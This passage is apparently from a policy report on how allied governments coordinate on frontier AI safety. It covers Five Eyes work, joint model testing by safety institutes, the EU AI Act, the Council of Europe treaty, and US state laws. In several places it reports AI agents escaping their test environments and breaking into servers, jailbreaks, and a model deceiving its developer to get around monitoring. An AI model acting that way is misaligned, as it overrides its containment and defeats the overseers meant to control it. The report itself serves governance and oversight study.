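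The ministers may have had criteria that they kept private, since adversaries could learn from a detailed list of worrying capabilities what to look for. But a fairly general criterion, such as the ability to carry out a long cyber attack without human help, would reveal very little. The EU's compute threshold is crude, but developers can work out before training whether a model will cross it, while the Sydney text gives them no way to make such a check.

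The ministers also made a more practical commitment to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models", partly to strengthen cyber security. They did not specify who would get access, or whether it would come before release. Still, the other four governments had reason to want the phrase in a text that an American minister endorsed, because the United States had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most advanced models in June.

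The ministers also shared lessons from national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their response to a hypothetical AI emergency. The communiqué doesn't describe the lessons.

### Is an intelligence alliance a good forum for AI safety?

One argument for using the Five Eyes is that some AI safety information is too dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model broke into a power company, for example, would help the next attacker. The five countries already have secure networks, staff with security clearances and decades of experience sharing more sensitive secrets. The G7 has no comparable system. In their renewed partnership on AI security, the United Kingdom and Canada plan to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting" (text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*).

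The alliance also includes the United States, where most of the leading developers are. American agencies co-signed the guides under both President Biden and President Trump, even though the Trump administration rejects mandatory rules for developers. Cooperation between agencies probably survives changes of government better than leaders' declarations, because it attracts less attention and rarely burdens companies.

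That last reason is also a weakness, because American participation in advice that demands little is poor evidence that the United States would accept anything stricter. When American agencies wanted something from AI developers, they acted outside the alliance. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which here means extracting a model's abilities by querying it on a huge scale. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reported that the agencies called on American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, alter the answers given to suspected copiers and share intelligence with one another. The agencies could make similarly specific and urgent requests about AI agents that escape their test environments.

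The alliance has no power over companies, but its members' parliaments could pass laws that would give it information. According to ASPI, Australia wants companies to report incidents involving rogue AI agents to the Australian Signals Directorate as well as to the victim. The directorate, which co-wrote the guide on agents, could share these reports with its partners in four other countries if the law allowed it. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that the British government is also considering compulsory reporting of serious incidents.

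Some existing powers might also help. Australia's domestic intelligence service, ASIO, told a parliamentary committee that current law lets it seek international production orders, which may give it access to data from AI companies overseas, according to ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026). That access would help ASIO find out what a suspected terrorist had asked a chatbot, but it wouldn't replace testing a model. The reply about national law is therefore convincing on access to information, but national law doesn't give the alliance a way to stop a dangerous release.

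If the five governments used those secure channels to agree that a model needed more scrutiny, outsiders could not tell whether the scrutiny was any good or had even happened. The agencies also have a conflict of interest, because a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to a service that breaks into foreign computers. They may therefore be slow to recommend restricting it. Publishing their conclusions while protecting their methods would reduce the secrecy problem, and the agencies already do roughly this in their joint guides. The conflict of interest is a good reason to leave the decision about a model to someone else.

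The criticism that the Five Eyes focus on hackers and neglect loss of control has been only partly fair since the guide on agents came out. Tight permissions, isolation and reliable logs limit the damage whether an agent has a malicious user or goes wrong by itself, so ordinary computer security covers more of the problem than one might expect. But it doesn't determine whether a developer should train or release a model, and the guide doesn't cover help in making biological weapons. The ministers in Sydney were also further behind than their own agencies. They wrote about risks from AI "when used by malicious actors", although a break-in by an AI that no malicious person had ordered had been reported six weeks earlier.

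The alliance also leaves out Japan and the EU, which has the strongest AI law. The five countries don't agree among themselves either. Chatham House pointed out that Australia and Canada joined a call by 20 countries and the EU in September for measures to control frontier models, but the United Kingdom did not.

Non-members also take part in some of this work, though. In November 2023, cyber agencies from 18 countries, including all seven in the G7, endorsed the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, a project led by the British and American agencies. In 2024 the five countries' ministers promised to support the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a much larger international group. Individual members can also work with non-members. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers from the two countries committed to explore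 closer work on testing between the British AI safety institute and its Norwegian counterpart, with their cyber agencies involved.

The Five Eyes can easily extend joint guidance to Japan or Germany because it is public, but an agency normally needs the originating country's consent before it passes classified intelligence to anyone else. The United Kingdom can tell Norway what British testers have found, for example, but it would need US consent to share evidence from the NSA.

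## How do government institutes test AI models together?

The findings British testers can share with Norway or any other ally depend on which models they get to test. In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. The wider group of allies mostly cooperates on how to test models, and rarely on whether a particular model is safe to release.

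### How a test works

To get access to a model for testing, an institute usually signs a memorandum of understanding with the developer. The memorandum sets out what each side intends to do but doesn't oblige the developer to hand over a model. In May 2026 the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements allow tests before and after release.

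The testers then decide what to measure. In 2026, an international network of institutes finished guidance that advises them to define their objective before choosing suitable benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this guidance and several essays by network members. In one essay, France's institute recommends that testers short of time or money ask which decision the test will inform and which results would change that decision. They can start with a quick test and look further only if it finds something.

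Next they run the model on the tasks. A model may fail because it lacks the skill, or because the testers gave it confusing instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. So they adjust the instructions, tools and time until they think they have seen the best the model can do, a process called elicitation. With AI agents, they also need to read the whole record of what the agent did. In Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations, gave the example of an agent booking a flight. Testers who only check the final booking could miss a huge mistake that the agent made along the way.

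The testers report their findings to the developer, usually in private, so that it can fix problems before release. They may later publish a report that leaves out the dangerous parts. Canada's institute argues for disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding details such as questions about biological weapons and successful jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Another reason to keep the questions secret is that a later model's good score would mean little if its training data included them.

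The American centre used to publish some of its results, including an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It had stopped doing so by November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that Congress had been asking why since August.

### Five institutes compared

The AI Security Institute, a directorate of the British science ministry, has no legal power to demand a model, but it has far more money than the American centre. The Associated Press put the American budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British one, which would be roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

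The American centre is close to the developers, but it is small and unsettled. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could tone down findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

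The center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It still produces useful work. With the NSA and CISA, it wrote ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents break out of their limits during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices include notifying the government and confirming that the agents are contained before letting them resume work.

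Canada set up its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. In December 2026 it added C$2 million for research on cyber defence, days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on some of its systems, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Japan's institute is part of the Japanese government's Information-technology Promotion Agency and has worked a lot on testing in languages other than English. Neither institute can compel a developer to provide a model.

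The EU's AI Office can, within limits, require developers to give it access to their models, and it can penalise those that refuse. But its powers cover models on the EU market, so they are less useful before a release. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also worked on research and industrial policy, so its headcount is a poor guide to how much testing it can do.

### Testing by permission

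The British institute depends on developers' consent to test their models before launch. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give it early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says British officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist. But at about the same time, the institute still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

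Later that month, a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the American government had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard carried the Bloomberg report as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request was consistent with a June executive order under which developers may voluntarily show certain models to the American government before any other "trusted partner". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

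On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute would, after all, be able to test models before release. Asked how long this would last, he said people had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on another country's technology, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

So in practice, the allies' best-funded institute needs permission from both the developer and Washington. Hiring private evaluators doesn't remove this need. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside firms as a check on their companies' safety practices but, as the Associated Press noted, the companies can limit what those firms see or stop using them.

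Open-weight models are the exception, but a government can usually test them only after publication, when they cannot be recalled. Still, tests of closed models give some warning of what open ones will soon do. The AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So if Britain misses a test of a closed model, it also has less time to prepare for an open model with similar skills.

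### The international network

Nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU, and New Zealand is the only Five Eyes country that is not a member.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A later post, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, described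 it as a new focus on the science behind evaluation. Politics probably played a part too. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, and a network about measurement is easier for the Trump administration to stay in.

In its first year the network ran three joint testing exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Led by* | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (hacking) |
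| *Models tested* | one, open-weight | two, open-weight | four, anonymised |
| *Subject* | general knowledge, invented answers, languages | obeying safety rules in different languages | behaviour and hacking skills of AI agents |
| *Languages* | several | ten | nine, for fraud and data leaks |

The first joint exercise was a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the institutes documented their methods for comparison and used two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, partly to learn how to make such tools work together. The second exercise examined whether models follow their safety rules as well in other languages, such as Kiswahili, as in English. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes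 the exercise's purpose as building a better shared way to test across languages.

The institutes learned from these early exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. That page describes the third exercise, which had two parts and was the largest up to then.

In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the institutes tested two models as agents, giving them about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools. France and Kenya wrote some of the tasks, and six institutes translated material into their own languages and marked the answers. The models behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tasks. The better model's highest score in any language was about 57%, and the other's was about 35%. In an earlier exercise, where models only had to converse, the best scores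 reached 99%. The comparison is rough because the models, topics and amount of data differed between the exercises, but those differences alone can't easily explain such a large gap.

The institutes also tried using two other models to grade the agents, which would save a lot of human labour. The two models disagreed with the human markers 23% and 28% of the time. In most languages they were too lenient, so an institute that used them unsupervised would often have passed behaviour that a person would have failed.

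For the part on hacking, the British and Australian institutes and the AI Office ran two open models on two public benchmarks. They first used the same settings to check that their set-ups matched, and then each varied different factors. One model did worse when they raised the "temperature", a setting for how random its output is, and the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text each agent could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. The models ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed.

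If a model solved 100 of 200 hacking tasks, those rates would mean that faults affected between 13 and 40 of its 100 failures. Its true success rate could then be as high as 70%, rather than the reported 50%, though it might have failed some of the affected tasks even in a working environment. In a safety test, such errors make a dangerous model look less capable than it is.

Because the institutes divided the work between them, the exercise provides little evidence about whether two of them would independently reach the same verdict on a model. The network said it wanted to improve its methods more than to measure these particular models, and it warned that the exercise covered few models and had limited statistical power.

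The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the other two, both of which took place after President Trump returned to office. It is still a member of the network, but its institute, which has agreements covering five of the biggest developers, apparently did not take part in most of the joint testing.

### Work between pairs of governments

The United Kingdom and Canada first agreed to work together on the science of AI safety in May 2024. They renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026, when Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, visited London, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The day before, Narayan had announced that British testers would again see unreleased American models.

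In the text published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the two governments say they want security standards compatible enough for each to recognise good practice under the other's. They will regularly share information on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them. They promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, the two steps that would bring the institutes closest. A Canadian tester on secondment in London could be very useful to Canada, but the developer, and perhaps Washington, would presumably decide whether that person could have access to an unreleased American model.

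The EU and Canada have a broader digital partnership, which also covers chips, weather forecasting and submarine cables. Its council first met in Montréal in December 2025 and agreed to "deepen bilateral engagement" between the Canadian institute and the AI Office, with the possibility of more detailed cooperation later (Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025)). Early warning may be the most useful to Canada of the kinds of cooperation that Ursula von der Leyen proposed in September 2026. Developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which could then warn Canada long before a test was scheduled.

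Canada and Germany have put much more money into research outside government. In September 2026 LawZero, a non-profit founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received C$300 million from the two governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Canada's share is C$150 million (Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*), which is three times the original five-year funding for its own institute.

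LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor AI agents and keep them within limits. The money will pay for researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. This gives the two countries some safety research that no American developer can stop by withdrawing access. Even if the system works, developers will have to choose to use it, or governments will have to require them to.

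### What mutual recognition would need

Under mutual recognition, one state accepts test results or certificates from another, so a developer doesn't have to repeat the same test in London, Ottawa and Brussels. The EU and Canada plan exploratory talks on this for AI-enabled products and for cybersecurity, building on their existing trade agreement. The talks concern conformity assessments, in which a testing body checks a product against legal requirements. That suits an AI system inside a medical device, but the allies have no common requirements for the dangerous capabilities of frontier models to test against.

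If they agreed on one, they would also need a shared protocol that fixes the tasks, settings, number of attempts and scoring, since the network's exercises showed how much such details can matter. The network's guidance is a start. A regulator would also need the full logs, or it could conclude that a model is harmless when the test environment was faulty.

Testing teams would also need comparable access to models. A team that gets a month with a model and can switch off its safeguards will learn more than one that gets a few days with the public version. If the developer changes the model after the test, the certificate no longer describes the version on sale, so the agreement would have to define which changes require a new test.

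Secrecy is probably the hardest part of joint testing. Developers want to protect their models, and testers want to keep their questions out of training data. The American standards institute, which houses the centre, already runs tests on data that it keeps from developers. Governments also have classified information about threats, and an ally can't apply Washington's threshold for a covered model without knowing what that threshold is. One institute could run another's secret questions on its own computers and send back only the scores, but the other would then have to trust work it had not seen.

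Accreditation could supply some of that trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. It claims that safety claims rely entirely on tests by companies or vendors they select, which is an overstatement because government institutes also test models. If accredited testers in several countries used the same protocol, Canada could more easily accept a Japanese result.

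### Does shared science change what gets released?

Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, argues that shared science makes lasting action possible. She heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, and she counts the network among the most tangible results of the AI summits. Her argument has some merit, because technical staff can keep comparing methods while their ministers disagree. The network has survived a change of American government, a change of name and a summer in which Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, and it still agreed on its first guidance.

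Her example of aviation supports the case less than it seems to. She credits much of the fall in accidents to the International Civil Aviation Organization, founded in 1944, which replaced a patchwork of national rules with a common framework. That framework included rules as well as science, and national authorities could ground an aircraft that broke the rules. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reported Solomon similarly saying that safe AI will require "global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation". But testing regulates developers only if someone is required to act on the results.

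There is little public evidence so far that government institutes test AI models together. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports, citing people close to the matter, that agencies within the American Commerce Department tested Anthropic's Fable model and approved it for launch. Three days after the launch in June 2026, the administration froze foreigners' access to it, partly because of a suspected jailbreak. Anthropic replied that rival models had the same capability. If the jailbreak was serious, the testers had missed it or thought it acceptable. If Anthropic was right, the government overrode a sound test. Either way, the approval didn't settle the matter. Mythos 5.1 was launched even though Britain could not test it.

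Some of the institutes' influence may be hidden from the public. A developer may fix a flaw after a private report without delaying the launch, and neither side has much reason to publicise the fix. This is a good argument for keeping the institutes, but it applies mainly to tests of particular unreleased models. The network anonymised the models in its third joint exercise, so no customer or regulator could act on the scores. The joint exercises would matter more if the AI Office used the resulting methods in its own evaluations, because a developer that did badly would then have to answer to a regulator.

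## Which binding laws exist, and how far do they reach across borders?

Among the countries in the four forums, only the EU and a few American states have laws that let an authority penalise a company for how it handles a frontier model. Canada's bill lapsed, and Japan's law carries no penalties. Australia plans a bill for 2027, and the British government promised legislation in 2024 but has not introduced it. The EU's law matters most to the other allies because it also applies to their companies.

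### Whom the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (*Article 2*, as amended in 2026 and reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name, even for free. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can reach the market as a download, through a cloud service, inside another product, or through an API, which lets other companies' software use it.

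Developers must comply with the EU AI Act to enter the European market. The act applies to OpenAI in San Francisco and would apply equally to a developer in Toronto or Hangzhou with European users. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before launch, so that the AI Office has a local contact.

The rule for AI systems, meaning applications built on models, reaches further because it also covers foreign suppliers and users if people in the EU use the system's output. A recruitment firm in Toronto that ranks job applicants for an employer in Paris could fall under the act without selling any software in France.

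A developer can stay outside the EU's AI Act by not supplying its model to the EU. If it clearly rules out European use and another company builds the model into a product for Europe anyway, the second company counts as the provider under the Commission's guidelines. This closes a loophole, but the second company would have to document and perhaps evaluate a model it did not train.

The act exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts models whose sole purpose is scientific research.

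### Which models pose a systemic risk

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The strictest duties begin at 10^25 FLOP. Above that threshold, according to the Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk.

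Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula, which is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model used in the safety institutes' first joint exercise, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on that much data takes roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold.

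A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

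The power to designate matters because compute is only a rough guide to danger. Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less compute, and a model can gain hacking ability from good tools without further training. In May 2026 the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the compute threshold as under review. A higher threshold would exclude models no longer close to the frontier, but some of those can still do harm.

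### What providers must do

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Those whose models pose a systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, including by red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
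- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

The European Commission counts loss of control as a systemic risk, so a developer that tested only for misuse by criminals would not have done enough.

The act exempts providers of open-weight models from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses a systemic risk. That exception is one of the act's better choices, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Someone who alters a published model becomes its new provider only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be more than 10^25 FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever does it will almost never have a provider's duties.

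### The code of practice

The act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding. Kroet (2025) reported that the first 26 companies to sign still had to comply with the act itself. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets the same duties by other means. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

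By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. Meta declined to sign, and no Chinese developer is on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but it had never filed a report under the G7's Hiroshima process, which suggests that companies are more likely to sign up to a voluntary code when a legal duty backs it.

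The code is also more precise than the act. Its safety chapter gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach at least 29 days after documenting it. The code didn't apply in Australia, but the comparison shows the value of a fixed deadline over wording like "as appropriate" or "without undue delay".

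### Fines and enforcement

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not issue fines under them for the first year. It promised to presume good faith from signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules in full, except against providers of models already on the market in August 2025, who have until August 2027 to comply.

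Under *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, and so to all the large developers. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

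Little enforcement is on the public record so far. OpenAI filed an incident report with the AI Office about the German wiki, but it had not caught the takeover itself, and a duty to report only works if the company notices the incident. The power to fine is also recent, and such cases take time. Under the EU's law on online platforms, for example, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later.

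### Models that stay inside the company

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes the same activities. The exclusion is reasonable for a university laboratory, which shouldn't need legal advice for every experiment. It is much harder to defend for a frontier developer whose unreleased agents can reach the internet, given that the incidents at Hugging Face and Medicare both began inside OpenAI.

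The exclusion has limits. The Commission considers a model used internally to be placed on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that checks every answer of a public chatbot might therefore count as placed on the market, but one that only helps a company's researchers design the next model probably would not.

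Recital 97, in the act's preamble, contains an exception for purely internal processes, but according to the Commission's 2024 document, models with systemic risk cannot benefit from it. On a broad reading, that would bring the most powerful in-house models under the act. However, EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, not to override its articles. It is also hard to argue that a model used only by staff in California is on the European market.

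Another argument relies on the exclusion's exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the act still covers. The agents did act on real servers at Hugging Face. But under the act, such testing means a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had tried to keep its agents isolated. A court could reasonably conclude that the accident didn't count as real-world testing.

The act regulates models more effectively when a company intends to sell them in Europe, because the duty to notify can begin during training and the risk assessment has to cover development. A developer that uses its best model only internally may have no obligations to the AI Office, however dangerous the model is.

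### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In 2026 the EU delayed parts of the act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. The delays affect the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or control machinery, but not the duties on frontier models.

| Rule | New date |
|---|---|
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
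| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (16 months later than planned) |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 (12 months later than planned) |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the dates for content marking and high-risk uses. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the fixed dates replaced a Commission plan to tie the delay to whether companies had what they needed to comply. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the EU may have to move them again if the technical standards are still not ready.

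The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and testing bodies the act requires. Any allied agreement that depends on national regulators could face the same problem, because setting up an office that can apply a rule takes much longer than passing the rule.

The EU used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support this. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, is therefore slightly too generous when it maintains that the EU rolled back nothing already in force. But the changes also gave the AI Office broader oversight of general-purpose models and of AI built into very large online platforms, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

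### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Framework Convention on AI is the only AI treaty that Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU have all signed. It isn't in force, and it would bind states, not companies.

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, protect democratic institutions from it, and provide for transparency, oversight and accountability. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The treaty does not set a compute threshold, require tests or impose fines.

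The treaty's rules apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each state must "address risks and impacts" but can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change that choice later. The European Commission (2025) recommended that the EU apply the principles through the AI Act. Norway chose to apply them to companies, while Ukraine opted for other measures. Nearly all frontier models come from private companies, so the weakest part of the treaty covers their developers.

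Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises this lack of clarity and what it calls a "blanket exemption" for national security. Under the official text, security agencies should still respect international law and democratic institutions, but a state need not apply any of the treaty's safeguards to those agencies. National defence is entirely outside the treaty's scope.

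The treaty also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, except for testing that could interfere with human rights. This exception is broader than the EU's. An agent that opened medical records during a test could plausibly fall under it, even if no one had planned a real-world trial.

By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, at a meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. In principle, Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay could supply the other four, and the treaty would then enter into force without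 any G7 country having ratified it in its own right.

Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives two explanations for why governments have been slow to ratify the treaty. The ordinary one is that ratification can require a vote in parliament and new domestic laws. The more political one is that ratification would also set up a conference of the parties to interpret the treaty and monitor how states apply it, while a government that only signs gets credit for supporting the treaty without that scrutiny. Signatories do have to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but this duty is so general that it is hard to think of anything a frontier developer does that would put a state in breach of it.

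### Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia

In June 2022 Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. Critics complained that the bill left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations. The government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

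Bill C-8, introduced that June, concerns cyber security in sectors such as banking, telecommunications and energy. Like the G7's work on finance, it protects possible targets of an attack but places no obligations on AI developers. Canada's privacy law reaches foreign companies with a real connection to the country, and the privacy commissioner opened an investigation of OpenAI under it in 2023. That law covers the misuse of Canadians' personal data, so it would not apply to a model that helps someone build a weapon.

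The British government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. No government bill has followed. The closest Britain has to a binding law on these models is the Online Safety Act of 2023, which covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web. It applies to services abroad that have many British users, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue. But the Act concerns illegal content and harm to children, so a model capable of hacking into power stations could still comply with it fully.

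Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 puts promoting AI first. It directs businesses to cooperate with the government's policies and lets the government investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but it imposes no fines. Companies in Japan often follow official guidance anyway because they care about their relationship with ministries, though an American developer with a small Tokyo office has less reason to do so.

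Australia decided to require incident reporting only after the Medicare breach. Its planned law would cover incidents that AI agents cause, a narrower scope than that of the EU's act but closer to the failures that have occurred.

### California, New York and Illinois

Most leading developers have their headquarters in California, so the state can regulate them directly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, so Llama 3.1 405B would fall under the EU rules but not the Californian ones. The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

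Those developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

Unlike the EU's act, SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is the best existing answer to the gap in the European law, though it relies on the developer's own assessment, and the public doesn't see the summaries.

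The definition of an incident is much weaker. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. On a plain reading, the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified, since nobody was hurt and the agents were trying to pass an exam.

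New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office to oversee developers. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. The Trump administration wants federal law to override such state laws.

US state laws on particular uses can also affect developers. In Illinois, employers must tell workers when they use AI in hiring or promotion, and may not use it in ways that discriminate. Another Illinois law bans companies from offering AI therapy to people in the state, with fines of up to $10,000. It would also cover a Canadian or British chatbot company that offered therapy to someone in Chicago.

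| Law | Who is covered | Trigger | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
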